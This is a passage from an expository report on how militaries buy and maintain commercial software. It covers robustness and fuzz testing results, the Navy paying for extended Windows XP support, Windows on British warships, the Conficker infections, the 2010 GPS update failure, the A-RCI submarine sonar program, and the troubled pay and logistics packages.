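Ballista then combines the values automatically. The function that reads from a file takes a file, a buffer (the stretch of memory where the data should go) and a length. With 13, 15 and 16 test values, that gives 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. For the seven functions with more than 5,000 combinations, the researchers ran a random sample of 5,000. For each test, the tool sets up the conditions (for example, by creating the file), makes a single call in a separate process, records the outcome and cleans up. A full run took about three hours.

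The researchers graded outcomes on the CRASH scale, which Koopman and colleagues had defined in 1997:

| Grade | What happens after the call |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs, or the failure spreads to other programs |
| Restart | The calling program hangs, and someone has to kill and restart it |
| Abort | The calling program terminates abnormally |
| Silent | The system gives no error code although the input was invalid |
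| Hindering | The system gives the wrong error code, which may lead to the wrong repair |

This order of severity suits a desktop computer. On a system with backups, a Silent or Restart failure may be worse than an Abort, because the backup takes over only if it detects that the main computer has failed. The 1998 version of Ballista could not detect Silent or Hindering failures, because a tester has to know the right answer to recognize them.

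A small example shows how the scoring works. Take the function that writes to a file, with the file already open for writing, and give it two buffers and two lengths. One of the buffers is NULL, an address that points to nothing. Kropp and colleagues found that several operating systems behaved like this:

| Buffer | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 | Returns normally |
| Valid | 16 | Writes 16 bytes |
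| NULL | 0 | Returns normally |
| NULL | 16 | Abort |

One call in four fails, so the function's failure rate is 25 percent. The bad buffer does no harm when the length is zero, so a tester who tried only that length would have missed the problem. The lists therefore need ordinary values as well as strange ones.

Now suppose that the operating system has only one other function, which closes a file, and that it passes both of its two tests. Counting every test equally, 1 in 6 fails, or about 17 percent. But that gives more weight to functions with many parameters, because they generate more combinations. The normalized failure rate is the average of the functions' own rates:

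(25% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 12.5%

The choice of measure makes a large difference. On IBM's AIX, about 18 percent of all tests failed, but the normalized failure rate was 10 percent.

### Results for Unix and Windows

Kropp and colleagues tested ten POSIX systems in 1998, each with as many of the 233 functions as its vendor supplied.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with at least one failure | Normalized failure rate |
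|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 42% | 10.0% |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 49% | 11.9% |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 42% | 12.6% |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 186 | 51% | 13.1% |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 45% | 14.6% |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 53% | 15.1% |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 54% | 16.4% |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 56% | 20.3% |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 63% | 22.7% |

More than 99 percent of the failures in these rates were Aborts, which stop one program and leave the rest of the machine running. The rates exclude Catastrophic failures because the crashes made it hard to keep the data. Irix, HP-UX and LynxOS each had one function that an ordinary user's program could call to crash the whole system. This finding is more serious than the averages because an operating system is supposed to protect itself from the programs it runs. Koopman and colleagues had noted a year earlier that some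 of the systems they tested were already in safety-critical and mission-critical use.

The ranking of the systems is less reliable than the general finding. In the 1997 tests of five systems, QNX had many Aborts, and FTX, made for Stratus high-availability computers, did much better overall. But FTX had more Silent failures, so a buyer who cared most about undetected errors would have ranked QNX above FTX. Each result also applied only to the version tested. An earlier version of Mach had 92 Catastrophic failures, and the version in the published comparison had none.

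By 2000 the group had extended the tests to 15 systems and could detect Silent failures. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) reports that the systems returned an error code in only 55 to 76 percent of the tests with exceptional input. Between 18 and 33 percent of the tests ended in an Abort, and roughly 6 to 19 percent ended in a Silent failure, with no sign of an error. Five of the systems crashed completely after a single call. Silent failures probably matter most for a weapon or a ship, because the software carries on with a bad value and the crew has no warning.

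Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) then tested Windows for *Robustness Testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*. They ran over two million tests on six versions, covering 237 functions and system calls, and similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE. The researchers saw no system crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux. These results would have helped buyers choose among Microsoft's products, since they could tell little from the brand about whether one bad program could crash the machine.

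### The fuzz studies

The Wisconsin researchers needed even less preparation. They used a program called fuzz to generate random characters and fed these to utilities, the small programs that come with an operating system for jobs such as sorting text. A utility failed if it crashed or stopped responding. Miller, Fredriksen and So tried almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of Unix and crashed 24 to 33 percent of them, according to their first report, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989). The version published in 1990 gives 25 to 33 percent. Barton Miller later described the journal and conference reviews as hostile and insulting.

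| Year | Software tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unix utilities | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Utilities on seven commercial Unix systems | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux utilities | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU utilities | 6% |
| 2000 | 33 Windows NT applications, random typing and mouse use | 45% |
| 2020 | Linux utilities | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS utilities | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD utilities | 19% |

*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995), which the Air Force partly funded, found that all three commercial systems that could be compared with 1990 had improved. HP-UX improved the most, with its failure rate falling from 33 to 18 percent. Yet about 40 percent of the bugs the group had reported in 1990 were still there in the same form, even though the group had published the file and line number of the faulty code and people had downloaded the tools and bug reports over 2,000 times. Publication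 alone was evidently not enough to discipline the makers of commercial parts, which McNally had hoped it would do.

Free software failed less often than commercial software, so price and a corporate vendor were poor guides to robustness. The GNU utilities, written by volunteers around the world, had the lowest failure rate, followed by Linux. Miller and colleagues thought that users who could read the source code often found and fixed bugs themselves, though they also pointed out that a large company has to support many more machines and versions. A chapter in Kanoun and Spainhower's *Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (2008) cites several later studies in which open-source products did not have significantly more critical failure modes than commercial ones.

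The 1995 group could not crash any of the network services it tested, or the server that draws windows on a Unix screen. It suggested that vendors paid more attention to these basic components than to the small utilities, which bring little recognition. But 26 percent of the 38 applications with windows and menus that it tested failed on legal input, the kind that a user could produce with a keyboard and mouse.

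Forrester and Miller's *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (2000), funded in part by DARPA, tested applications with random but valid keystrokes and mouse clicks. This input crashed 21 percent of the applications, including Microsoft Word and Internet Explorer 4.0, and hung another 24 percent. The researchers also sent random versions of the internal messages that Windows uses to pass user input to programs. One method of sending them crashed or hung 82 percent of the applications, and a second method 97 percent. Windows itself would be unlikely to send such messages, but any application on the machine could send them to any other.

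Windows NT itself did not crash during the final tests. An early version of the fuzz tool, which had a bug that made it click only in the top left corner of the screen, had occasionally crashed NT, but the researchers could not reproduce the crash reliably. Other work that Forrester and Miller cite found failure rates below 1 percent for a few simple NT utilities, so the high rates apply to the large desktop applications.

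They could trace the cause in only two of the applications, a text editor and a web browser, because only those had public source code. Unix vendors had given the group reasonable access to their code in 1990 and 1995. Some database companies, whose products the group did not test, used their license agreements to forbid customers from reporting bugs or performance figures. A military buyer who relied on published tests would not have found those products in them.

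Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the original experiment on three current systems in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2020). The failure rate for Linux had risen from 9 percent in 1995 to 12 percent, and for MacOS from 7 percent in 2006 to 16 percent. Part of the rise comes from harder tests. The older studies used inputs of at most 100 kilobytes, and three of the nine Linux failures needed larger ones. Without those three, the Linux rate is about 8 percent, slightly better than in 1995, but the MacOS rate is still worse than in 2006 when counted the same way.

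The causes were familiar. One program, which checks documents for unmatched markers, had space to store 100 markers but did not check whether it had exceeded that limit, a bug that dated from 1994. Crashes from division by zero, however, had disappeared. Fourteen utilities rewritten in Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors, did no better, since three of them hung. But the sample was small, and two of the three were extremely slow rather than stuck.

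### What the failure rates mean

None of these percentages is a rate of failure in service. Kropp and colleagues state plainly that they were not trying to predict how often software fails in normal operation. To get that figure, a buyer would also need to know how often bad values reach the function:

failures per hour = calls per hour × share of calls with bad input × share of bad inputs that cause a failure

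Ballista estimates only the last term, and it gives every value on the researchers' list equal weight. Suppose two programs run on operating systems with the same Ballista score, and each makes a million calls an hour to functions that fail on 20 percent of bad inputs. If one call in a million carries a bad value in the first program, it fails about every five hours. If one call in ten billion does in the second, it fails about every 50,000 hours, or once in nearly six years.

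The tests also count each way of triggering a failure separately, so one bug can account for hundreds of counted failures. Koopman and colleagues defend this by arguing that users care about how likely they are to run into trouble and can seldom repair the cause. However, a vendor might greatly improve a poor score by fixing a single line of code. Because Ballista makes one call at a time, it can also miss failures that depend on timing or on a long sequence of events.

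A program can also pass these tests while giving wrong answers. The Patriot battery at Dhahran did not crash or hang when its clock drifted, and the radar data it received were valid, so tests of this type would probably not have found the fault.

Some vendors objected to counting these events as failures. Support staff at QNX told Koopman that a program that passes a bad value has a bug of its own, and that the operating system is not to blame. Koopman and colleagues accepted that this was true "from a certain point of view". The POSIX standard exempts some functions from having to survive bad input, including two that failed all their tests on Digital Unix. The designers of the Unix window system deliberately left out many checks to make it faster.

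The objection is stronger as a rule for programmers than as advice to a military buyer. If the calling program is also a commercial product, the buyer cannot correct it either, and each vendor can blame the other. Nearly all applications contain bugs, and an operating system that returns an error code gives the program a chance to recover, while an Abort terminates the program.

The studies do not show whether custom software would have done better, because they tested hardly any. Koopman and colleagues mention one earlier experiment on a special-purpose, fault-tolerant aerospace computer, which also had a Catastrophic failure. Kropp and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when guidance software written for the Ariane 4 failed under the new rocket's flight conditions. Neither case provides a failure rate to compare with those of the commercial systems.

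### Protective wrappers

A buyer who cannot change a commercial product can put a protective wrapper around it, which is glue code that inspects each call before passing it on. Koopman and colleagues give an example from QNX, where a function that reports a file's details could hang if the program gave it one of two bad addresses. The wrapper checks for those two addresses and, if it finds one, returns an error code without calling the function. The program can then keep working until the vendor fixes the function in a later release.

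The Ballista team planned to generate wrappers automatically from the test results, according to Dizard. The tests suited this purpose because they were repeatable, so the team could usually identify the exact input that caused a crash. This was not possible with older tools based on random overload.

Every check takes some computing time, and developers often gave speed as their reason for leaving checks out. In *Robust Software*, DeVale and Koopman (2002) measured the slowdown on three systems. They made each system at least five times more robust, and the loss of performance was below 5 percent in nearly every case and usually below 2 percent. These results weaken the argument that robust software must be slow, but they are only a rough guide to how much checks added from outside would slow a system, because the study used general hardening techniques rather than wrappers specifically.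 DeVale and Koopman also asked three professional development groups to estimate the robustness of their own code. One group was very inaccurate, which suggests that a buyer should not rely on the developer's opinion.

Besides the computing time a wrapper uses, someone has to write and maintain it, and run the tests again whenever the vendor changes the product. A wrapper can easily reject an address that points to nothing, but it has more trouble catching one that looks plausible but is wrong. It also does nothing about valid inputs that the product handles badly.

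Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center later applied the approach to autonomous vehicles, where a faulty sensor may produce the bad values. The center's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* describes its toolkit, which works through a system's external interfaces, as many tests of AI models do. The toolkit sends abnormal data, including values that cause a division by zero, until the vehicle does something unsafe, and then reports the problem to the developers.

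## Vendor releases, patches and expired support in fleets, 2000 to 2020

A laboratory result applies to one version of a product, but a navy keeps a warship for decades, and in that time commercial vendors release many new versions to keep up with their competitors. The navy can make large changes to the ship's computers only in port.

Victor Basili and Barry Boehm, two software engineering researchers, tried to quantify this mismatch in 2001. They published ten statements about systems built from COTS products and called them hypotheses because the samples behind them were small. According to one, the average product has a new release every eight to nine months, and the vendor actively supports only the latest three. The interval comes from surveys presented at three annual workshops, which gave averages of 6.3, 8.5 and 8.75 months. The evidence for the number of supported releases is anecdotal,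 and products vary widely.

Suppose a shipbuilder installs a product on the day of its release, and new versions follow every 8.5 months. Support ends when the third later version appears:

3 × 8.5 months = 25.5 months

If the ship serves for 30 years, the vendor will bring out about 42 releases in that time:

360 months ÷ 8.5 months ≈ 42

A navy that upgrades only when support is about to lapse still has to upgrade about 14 times (360 ÷ 25.5). Some of the support may also run out before the ship sails. Basili and Boehm describe a developer on a 27-month project who saves money by ignoring new releases, then delivers a system whose parts are about to lose support.

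The work in each upgrade depends partly on how many products have to fit together. Among *n* products there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 4 products have 6 possible connections, 10 have 45 and 20 have 190. For this reason Basili and Boehm suggested that integration effort can grow as fast as the square of the number of products, and warned that even four can be too many. This is an upper limit, since many pairs never exchange data, and most of the evidence for it is anecdotal. More products also mean more frequent releases. If ten products each have a new release every 8.5 months, one arrives about every 26 days on average.

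Glue code also takes about three times as much effort per line as ordinary application code, by Basili and Boehm's estimate. They based this on medians of roughly 100 lines per person-month for glue code and 270 for applications. The glue code figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only 20 projects that differed greatly.

*Managing COTS Integration for High Integrity Systems* (Clark, 2003) looked at the same kind of data from 20 projects, 11 of them safety-critical. The difficulty of maintenance seemed to grow faster than the number of products, and having several configurations in use made it much worse. A fleet will almost always have several, because its ships are refitted at different times. Some projects put wrappers around their commercial products so that they could replace one without disturbing the rest. Others stopped upgrading and bought the source code of the critical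 components, which presumably let them make their own repairs.

### Paying for Windows XP after its end of support

Microsoft supported Windows XP for much longer than the hypotheses would predict, from its introduction in 2001 until 8 April 2014. A ship in service for 30 years would outlast only two or three products supported for that long. Even so, the US Navy did not replace XP before support ended.

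The Navy already required vendor support for all the COTS software it used. In the U.S. Navy's *Moratorium on Microsoft Windows XP and All Prior Versions* (2013), Vice Admiral Kendall Card gave the managers of its main shore networks until the end of 2013 to move to Windows 7, and barred them from negotiating their own support contracts for XP. Card exempted ships until further notice.

The day after Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, the Navy announced in *Navy Systems Continuing to Operate with Windows XP or Older Operating Systems* (2014) that it had bought another year of support for shore systems. The agreement provided what the Navy called "minimal vulnerability support", which meant security fixes and little else. Only system owners with a waiver and a migration plan could use it, and they had to share the cost. Systems without a waiver risked disconnection from 9 May. By September,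 according to *Windows XP Eradication Efforts* (2014), the Navy expected its ships to need XP support beyond April 2015.

The press noticed the arrangement in June 2015, when the Navy extended it for $9,149,000. The official notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above*, lists options that could bring the total to about $30.8 million and run until June 2017. The Navy held no competition because only Microsoft could do the work. CIO's *The US Navy's warfare systems command just paid millions* (2015) reports that about 100,000 workstations still ran XP or other old Microsoft products, so the extension cost about $91 per machine. Bekker (2015), in *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy*, expected the annual cost to roughly double if the Navy needed a third year.

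Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015) notes that the Navy had already removed XP from its largest shore network. The remaining machines were harder to change. Steven Davis, a Navy spokesman, told CIO that older applications depended on the old Windows products. Bekker adds that ships at sea were unavailable for lengthy maintenance, and that delays in a network contract had held up the work ashore.

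The cause was therefore integration, together with the ships' schedules. The Navy had let its applications become dependent on one version of a product whose end date the vendor controlled. XP still worked, and Microsoft would still write patches for a fee. By 2015 the Navy was probably right to pay. According to an internal document quoted by CIO, without support people would go on discovering vulnerabilities in "critical command and control systems", with no patches to fix them. Hackett (2015), in *Why the U.S. Navy is still paying Microsoft millions for Windows XP*, thought a rushed replacement would have been more dangerous than the contract. The Army was in the same position with more than 8,000 devices.

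### Windows on British warships and submarines

In Britain, the argument about Windows began before the Type 45 destroyer entered service. BAE Systems, the country's main naval contractor, decided in about 2001 to base its future naval systems on Windows. This committed its subsidiary AMS to using Windows 2000 for the new destroyer's command system, the software the crew uses to track targets and control weapons. DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy will run on Windows for Warships* (2004) reports that some of AMS's own engineers strongly opposed the choice.

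Members of Parliament and security experts asked why the Ministry of Defence had not chosen Unix. A ministry spokesman said "it's not like we load everything with Windows and off we go" and described a long period of testing (HITB, 2004). Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, told Parliament that independent reviewers, whom he did not name, had found Windows 2000 "both safe and secure" when used with the original application software (Hansard, 2004). The navy was therefore installing it on some Trafalgar-class submarines, in a system that helps launch torpedoes and Tomahawk missiles.

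The most detailed case against Windows is The Register's *Windows for Warships nears frontline service* (2007), which focuses on the destroyers. A Type 45 has to shoot down missiles that may arrive 30 seconds after they appear on its radar, so the crew may have to let the computer fire by itself, perhaps for days at a time. If the system works 90 percent of the time against each missile, the ship has a 53 percent chance of surviving six of them (0.9 to the sixth power). A destroyer also exchanges data with many outside networks. The contractor's engineers would have to include large amounts of Windows code they did not fully understand, so they could not guarantee what the ship would do.

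The same article expresses much less concern about the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. They spend most of their time under water, where they receive a very slow one-way radio signal that has no direct connection to the command system. People also have to authenticate a launch order and turn physical keys. The article acknowledges that Windows would probably be an improvement for the fleet. Until a few years earlier, the older Type 42 destroyers had relied on a pair of computers with about 25 kilobytes of memory each, and at least four people on each ship did nothing but look after the command system.

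The ministry's answer dealt with the product as it stood in 2004 but was weaker on what would happen later. Tom's Hardware's *Nuclear Subs Now Run on Windows* reports that BAE finished refitting the twelve submarines in December 2008, ahead of schedule, with a mixture of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The Register's *Royal Navy completes Windows for Submarines™ rollout* (2008) adds that the installation on one Trident boat took only 18 days. Ordinary support for XP ended a little over five years after the refit. Parallel Parliament records that when the ministry was asked what it was doing to replace XP on nuclear submarines, it told Parliament that it was withholding the details for security reasons.

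In June 2017 the new aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth left its shipyard with what appeared to be Windows XP on some of its screens, more than three years after Microsoft ended support for it. Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Windows XP Spotted Aboard the U.K.'s Newest War Ship*, quotes the Ministry of Defence's reply that it had "absolute confidence" in the ship's security. The screens do not show what those computers controlled. Critics of Windows on British warships were mostly predicting trouble and could not point to a Windows command system that had failed on one. Their best points were about integration and support in later years, rather than a known defect in Windows.

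### The Conficker worm, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. It attacked Windows machines through a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch, and also spread on removable media such as USB drives, according to JVN's *Widespread Infection of Win32/Conflicker/Downadup Worm* (2009). In January 2009 it infected Intramar, an unclassified French navy network. Officials suspected that somebody had brought it in on a USB drive. They cut Intramar off from other military systems and told staff not to switch on their computers.

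The worm infection is well established, but the reported grounding of French navy fighters is not. The French newspaper Libération reported that the navy's Rafales could not take off on 15 and 16 January because they could not download their flight plans. Infowarrior's *French fighter planes grounded by computer virus*, which reposts a British press report, adds that the navy eventually got them going with another system. The navy said the worm had no effect on the availability of its forces, and Dark Reading's *Windows Worm Didn't Ground French Planes, Official Claims* reports that a defense ministry spokesperson denied the grounding outright. The chronology is also doubtful, because the reposted account dates the worm's detection to 21 January, after the aircraft had supposedly been stuck. The Aviationist's *French Navy Rafales grounded by a computer virus* (2009) reports that the navy's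 most sensitive network, Sicmar, escaped infection.

In Britain, The Aviationist reported that a worm reached 24 air force bases and three-quarters of the Royal Navy's ships, including the aircraft carrier HMS Ark Royal. On the ships it attacked NavyStar, the network crews used for email, records and internet access, which consisted of ordinary PCs in tougher cases. Softpedia's *An undisclosed computer worm wrecks havoc on the NavyStar networks* (2009) describes the network as expensive but not critical. The command systems that had worried the critics ran separately from NavyStar.

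Conficker exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, but the infections came largely from late patching. Microsoft had warned its customers several months earlier, and NDTV's *Virus 'grounds' French fighter planes* (2009) cites press claims that the French military ignored the warning. Windows was still fully supported, unlike the Navy's XP machines after 2014, but a vendor's patch protects a fleet only if somebody installs it. Patching was also not a complete defense, because Conficker could spread on USB drives.

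### The GPS update of January 2010

On 11 January 2010 the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control the GPS navigation satellites, and some military users began to lose the signal. The fault affected more than 8,000 receivers used in at least 86 weapon systems, according to SpaceNews. The Army suspended its use of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, because wrong information from a receiver could send a round into friendly troops or civilians. The Navy grounded the X-47B, an experimental drone, which the Air Force said cost almost $1 million a day. The drone's program manager said the interruption was short and a solution arrived within a month.

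The receivers contained a security module that checks whether a message really comes from GPS. Its software had been installed for some time, but the ground stations had never used it. When the new ground software sent a code for the receivers to authenticate, most makes handled it correctly, but one did not. GPS World's *New Kid on the Block* explains that the Air Force had published a document defining the interface, but manufacturers treated it as a voluntary guide. The magazine had first blamed the update in its headlines, but apologized after a reader argued that the receivers had never complied with the document and that the update had only exposed this. General Robert Kehler, head of Air Force Space Command, also blamed the receivers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

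The update was therefore incompatible with the receivers, but the mistake was in the receivers. They were military equipment rather than COTS products, and the Air Force issued the update, whereas with many cloud and satellite services the vendor does. The Air Force still bears some responsibility, because it had certified receivers with a function that nobody had used in service and then switched that function on for everyone at once. It also could not easily go back to the old version, because it needed the new one to control a satellite due for launch that spring.

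The repair was slow partly because nobody had a complete list of where the receivers were installed. Some users did not know whether they had a faulty one, because another manufacturer had built the circuit card into a larger box or put it out of reach. The Air Force paid the maker, Trimble, $900,000 to help find them. By early May Trimble had finished a permanent fix for one of the two affected models and was close to finishing one for the other.

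Later updates went better. The next one did not change anything that receivers depended on, and U.S. Strategic Command (2010) promised that it had been rigorously tested. During that testing, early in 2010, the Air Force discovered problems with some military receivers, according to *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System (GPS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. These may have been the same faults as in January, but either way, testing should include receivers before an update goes out. The Air Force reported in *Officials complete GPS software upgrade ahead of schedule* (2010) that users did not notice an update in December.

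### Submarine sonar: a fleet that planned for new releases

The US Navy's best-documented success with commercial technology is the Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion program, or A-RCI, which replaced the computers in its submarines' sonar systems. By the mid-1990s foreign submarines had become much quieter, and the Navy was losing its advantage in detecting them. A new sonar system normally took ten years or more to develop. The research budget for submarine sonar had also fallen by 70 percent since the Cold War, according to *Risk taking, commercial tech, and the ARCI program with Bill Johnson* (2022), Acquisition Talk's interview with the program's former deputy manager.

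The Navy kept the existing sensors and replaced the specially built processors with commercial ones. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006) describes how the engineers first separated the sonar software from the hardware with a layer of code called middleware, so that the same software could run on different processors. They also divided the software into modules and strictly controlled the connections between them. The applications that tied the Navy to Windows XP had no such protection, and the makers of the GPS receivers had been free to treat their interface document as advice. At first, submariners could view the towed sonar array on only one display station, when previously they could use any of several.

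The program produced a new software build every year and chose new processors every two years, but each submarine got new software only about every two years and new processors about every four. Over 30 years, that would be about 15 software changes and seven hardware changes. The two-year software interval is just within the 25.5 months of support that Basili and Boehm's figures imply, but it would be far too slow for security patches, since Conficker exploited the flaw it targeted within months.

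The schedule was fixed in advance, and a developer who missed the date had to wait for the next build. The Navy also had to pay for development, purchases and maintenance continuously, whereas a traditional program would have paid for them one after another. Crews had to retrain often and give up time in port. But the Navy got better sonar in return, while its payments to Microsoft only kept old software safe enough to use.

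Each software build went through four steps:

1. The program surveyed promising signal-processing methods from government laboratories, universities and companies.
2. It tested the more mature ones on recordings of real submarines, because artificial data had revealed few problems. A group of specialists and fleet representatives chose which methods went forward.
3. An integrator combined them into a complete processing system, and an independent team tested it on more recordings, with sailors taking part.
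4. The team tested the build at sea before the Navy added it to the standard system.

*Changes in Submarine Sonar* (Johnson, 2022) shows that the program also developed prototypes alongside the existing sonar. The Yorktown, by contrast, went to sea with a prototype controlling its engines.

Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, integrated and installed the winning entries but had no part in choosing them. Small firms could therefore compete with large ones, and competitors were generally expected to give the Navy rights to share their code as a condition of entry. This differs greatly from ordinary COTS software. The commercial part of A-RCI was mainly the processors, while the software that distinguished submarines from noise was written for the Navy, which had much more control over it than over Windows. The program is therefore better evidence for combining commercial hardware with well-managed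 custom software than for buying finished software from a vendor.

Commercial processors also took up less room, so engineers installed spares in the cabinets and left them switched on. If a processor failed, the crew could move its work to a spare without opening the cabinet, and contractors replaced the broken part after the voyage. The Navy could also reuse old components from upgraded submarines to keep the others running.

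Boudreau reproduces the program's own comparison, from July 2002, of two early builds with the older AN/BQQ-5 sonar. The figures are for towed-array sonar:

| Measure | Older sonar | 1998 build | 2000 build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' detection success | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| First detection and classification | Baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
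| Time holding a contact | Baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

The cost of processing fell to one-sixtieth of its earlier level. A preliminary Navy comparison, based on ten years of data, found that the whole system cost nearly five times less over its life than its predecessor, counting development, production and maintenance. Boudreau reports that processing capability rose sevenfold within 18 months, while Acquisition Talk describes a sevenfold rise in sensor performance. Boudreau's version is more plausible because the Navy had kept the old sensors. The program drew early praise from outsiders, including in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Undersea Weapons Science and Technology* (2000).

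DOT&E reported in *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion (A-RCI) AN/BQQ-10 (V) Sonar System* (2004) that the Navy had not operationally evaluated the three builds that followed the 2000 build. In its fiscal year 2007 review, *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Insertion*, DOT&E agreed that the sonar was better than the systems it replaced, but found too little test data to conclude that each new build was better than the last. The Navy's own testers had judged the 2004 build's under-ice sonar effective but too unreliable, and advised against using it in shallow water under pack ice until its reliability improved.

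DOT&E's fiscal year 2008 review of the same title was harsher. Across the builds up to 2004, the passive sonar worked against some classes of submarine in easy to moderate conditions, but not in more difficult ones or against modern threats. It did not help crews enough in crowded waters. DOT&E rated the whole system "not suitable" because of problems with reliability, training, documentation and supporting equipment. Eight submarines already had the 2006 build, although the Navy had not finished testing it.

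These findings do not invalidate the earlier results, because the 2002 figures compare A-RCI with the old sonar, partly on recordings of limited length, while DOT&E was looking at later builds on working submarines. But Boudreau found that full operational tests were too slow and expensive to fit between yearly builds, and thought that some upgrades might not need one. DOT&E objected that crews were going to sea with systems whose limits nobody yet knew, and that results came too late to improve the next build. DOT&E's argument is stronger for a warship, at least where a build adds important new functions.

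The Navy planned to slow the addition of new functions in fiscal year 2008, and a year later it was planning to do so in 2009. It continued to refresh the hardware, and in 2018 it ordered $33.8 million of equipment and software in the program's 2016 series from Lockheed Martin (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin to provide more upgrades for submarine sonar signal processing*, 2018).

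## Commercial packages for pay, logistics and health records, 2003 to 2026

The Navy's submarine sonar program bought commercial processors and kept control of the software that mattered most. For pay, supplies and medical records, the Department of Defense tried to buy finished software packages from PeopleSoft, Oracle and Cerner. It canceled the pay and supply programs before they replaced the old systems. The health record system, MHS GENESIS, failed its first operational tests but now runs in every major military hospital and clinic.

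Packages like these have a way of working built in. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) package, for instance, runs an organization's money, staff and stock from shared data, and its designers have already decided which steps make up a task and who approves them. Suppose the package is designed for one person to approve an order for spare parts, but an air base's rules require two. The base can drop the second signature and use the package as sold, or a contractor can add the second signature to the software. Somebody then has to check that change whenever the vendor issues a new version. One such change takes little work. After thousands of them, on top of the glue code that any package needs, the military has a product that nobody else uses, so other customers no longer find its bugs.

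Gary Bliss, who ran the Pentagon office that investigated the Air Force's failed supply system, goes further in *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (2013). He argues that the buyer of an ERP package is really buying a new set of business processes. If so, an organization that wants to keep its old processes should not buy one.

### When a product stops being commercial

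The Defense Science Board's *Buying Commercial* (2009) deals with what happens when the military modifies a product. The board advises the secretary of defense, and its task force included Noel Longuemare, who had co-signed the 1994 memorandum on Ada. The task force found that people in the department used the word "commercial" for eight different kinds of purchase:

| Level | What the department buys |
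|---|---|
| 1 | A product it uses as it is |
| 2 | A product with minor changes that do not affect how it works, such as green paint |
| 3 | A product it then alters significantly, for instance with armored doors |
| 4 | A product that the manufacturer alters significantly before delivery |
| 5 | An existing product with many military parts in place of the originals |
| 6 | A prototype that the manufacturer modifies to meet military requirements |
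| 7 | A new system made of parts that have each worked in other systems |
| 8 | A product that does not exist yet but will use commercial plants or processes |

Only the first two levels are close to COTS. Level 4 would also cover the military versions of AI models that some vendors make. The task force found that a manager could set out to buy at level 2 and end up at level 6 because of unforeseen requirements. The department's usual cost models were especially inaccurate for "minor" changes, so the manager might not notice until the money was spent.

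The law did little to stop this. Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD* quotes Scott Amey, a lawyer at a watchdog group, complaining that heavily modified products still qualified as commercial if they were "of a type" sold to the public. The Defense Department eventually agreed that sellers were abusing the phrase and asked Congress to delete it.

The task force's clearest example was an Army scout helicopter based on the Bell 407, a successful civilian model. The winning bid assumed civil certification, but Army engineers insisted on military certification soon after the award. The expected price rose from $8.5 million per aircraft to more than $14 million, and the department canceled the program in October 2008. The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship had a similar problem. A week before the contract award, with the designs already complete, the builders received final rules containing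 29,435 technical requirements, up from 15,261 in the draft. The cost of each ship rose from $220 million to over $500 million.

Military certification doesn't have to ruin a commercial design, however. The P-8A patrol aircraft, based on the Boeing 737, also had to satisfy the Navy's airworthiness engineers, and in 2009 it was close to its planned cost and schedule. The helicopter and the ship suffered because their requirements were set late. The task force recommended comparing the cost of requirements with their value before signing a contract, and accepting an "80 percent" solution if it was cheaper and available sooner. The task force studied mostly ships and aircraft, so its findings apply to office software only by analogy, but the pay and supply programs went wrong in much the same way.

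Sometimes a service finds it can drop the requirement. The Army had planned to spend $12,000 a unit on a communications device for soldiers, then found a commercial one for $2,000. Lieutenant General Susan Lawrence, its chief information officer, went through the specification to find out why the Army's version cost so much more. It required the display on the soldier's arm to survive two hours under a meter of water, and she pointed out that a soldier submerged that long would be dead.

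### Two programs canceled before they delivered

The Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS) was meant to give all the armed services a single system for pay and personnel records. Northrop Grumman won the work in 2003, with PeopleSoft's software as the core, according to an early Pentagon summary, *Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS)*. Stars and Stripes' *DIMHRS program dumped as a disaster* reports that the program was to merge up to 90 automated systems and employed 600 people at its peak.

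In February 2005, three months after the department accepted the design, GAO urged it to manage the requirements better. More than three years later, GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* found that the department still had no clear process for telling the Army how the system's capabilities differed from the Army's requirements. Without that information, the Army could not decide whether to change its own rules or ask for changes to the software. GAO warned of extensive and expensive further investment.

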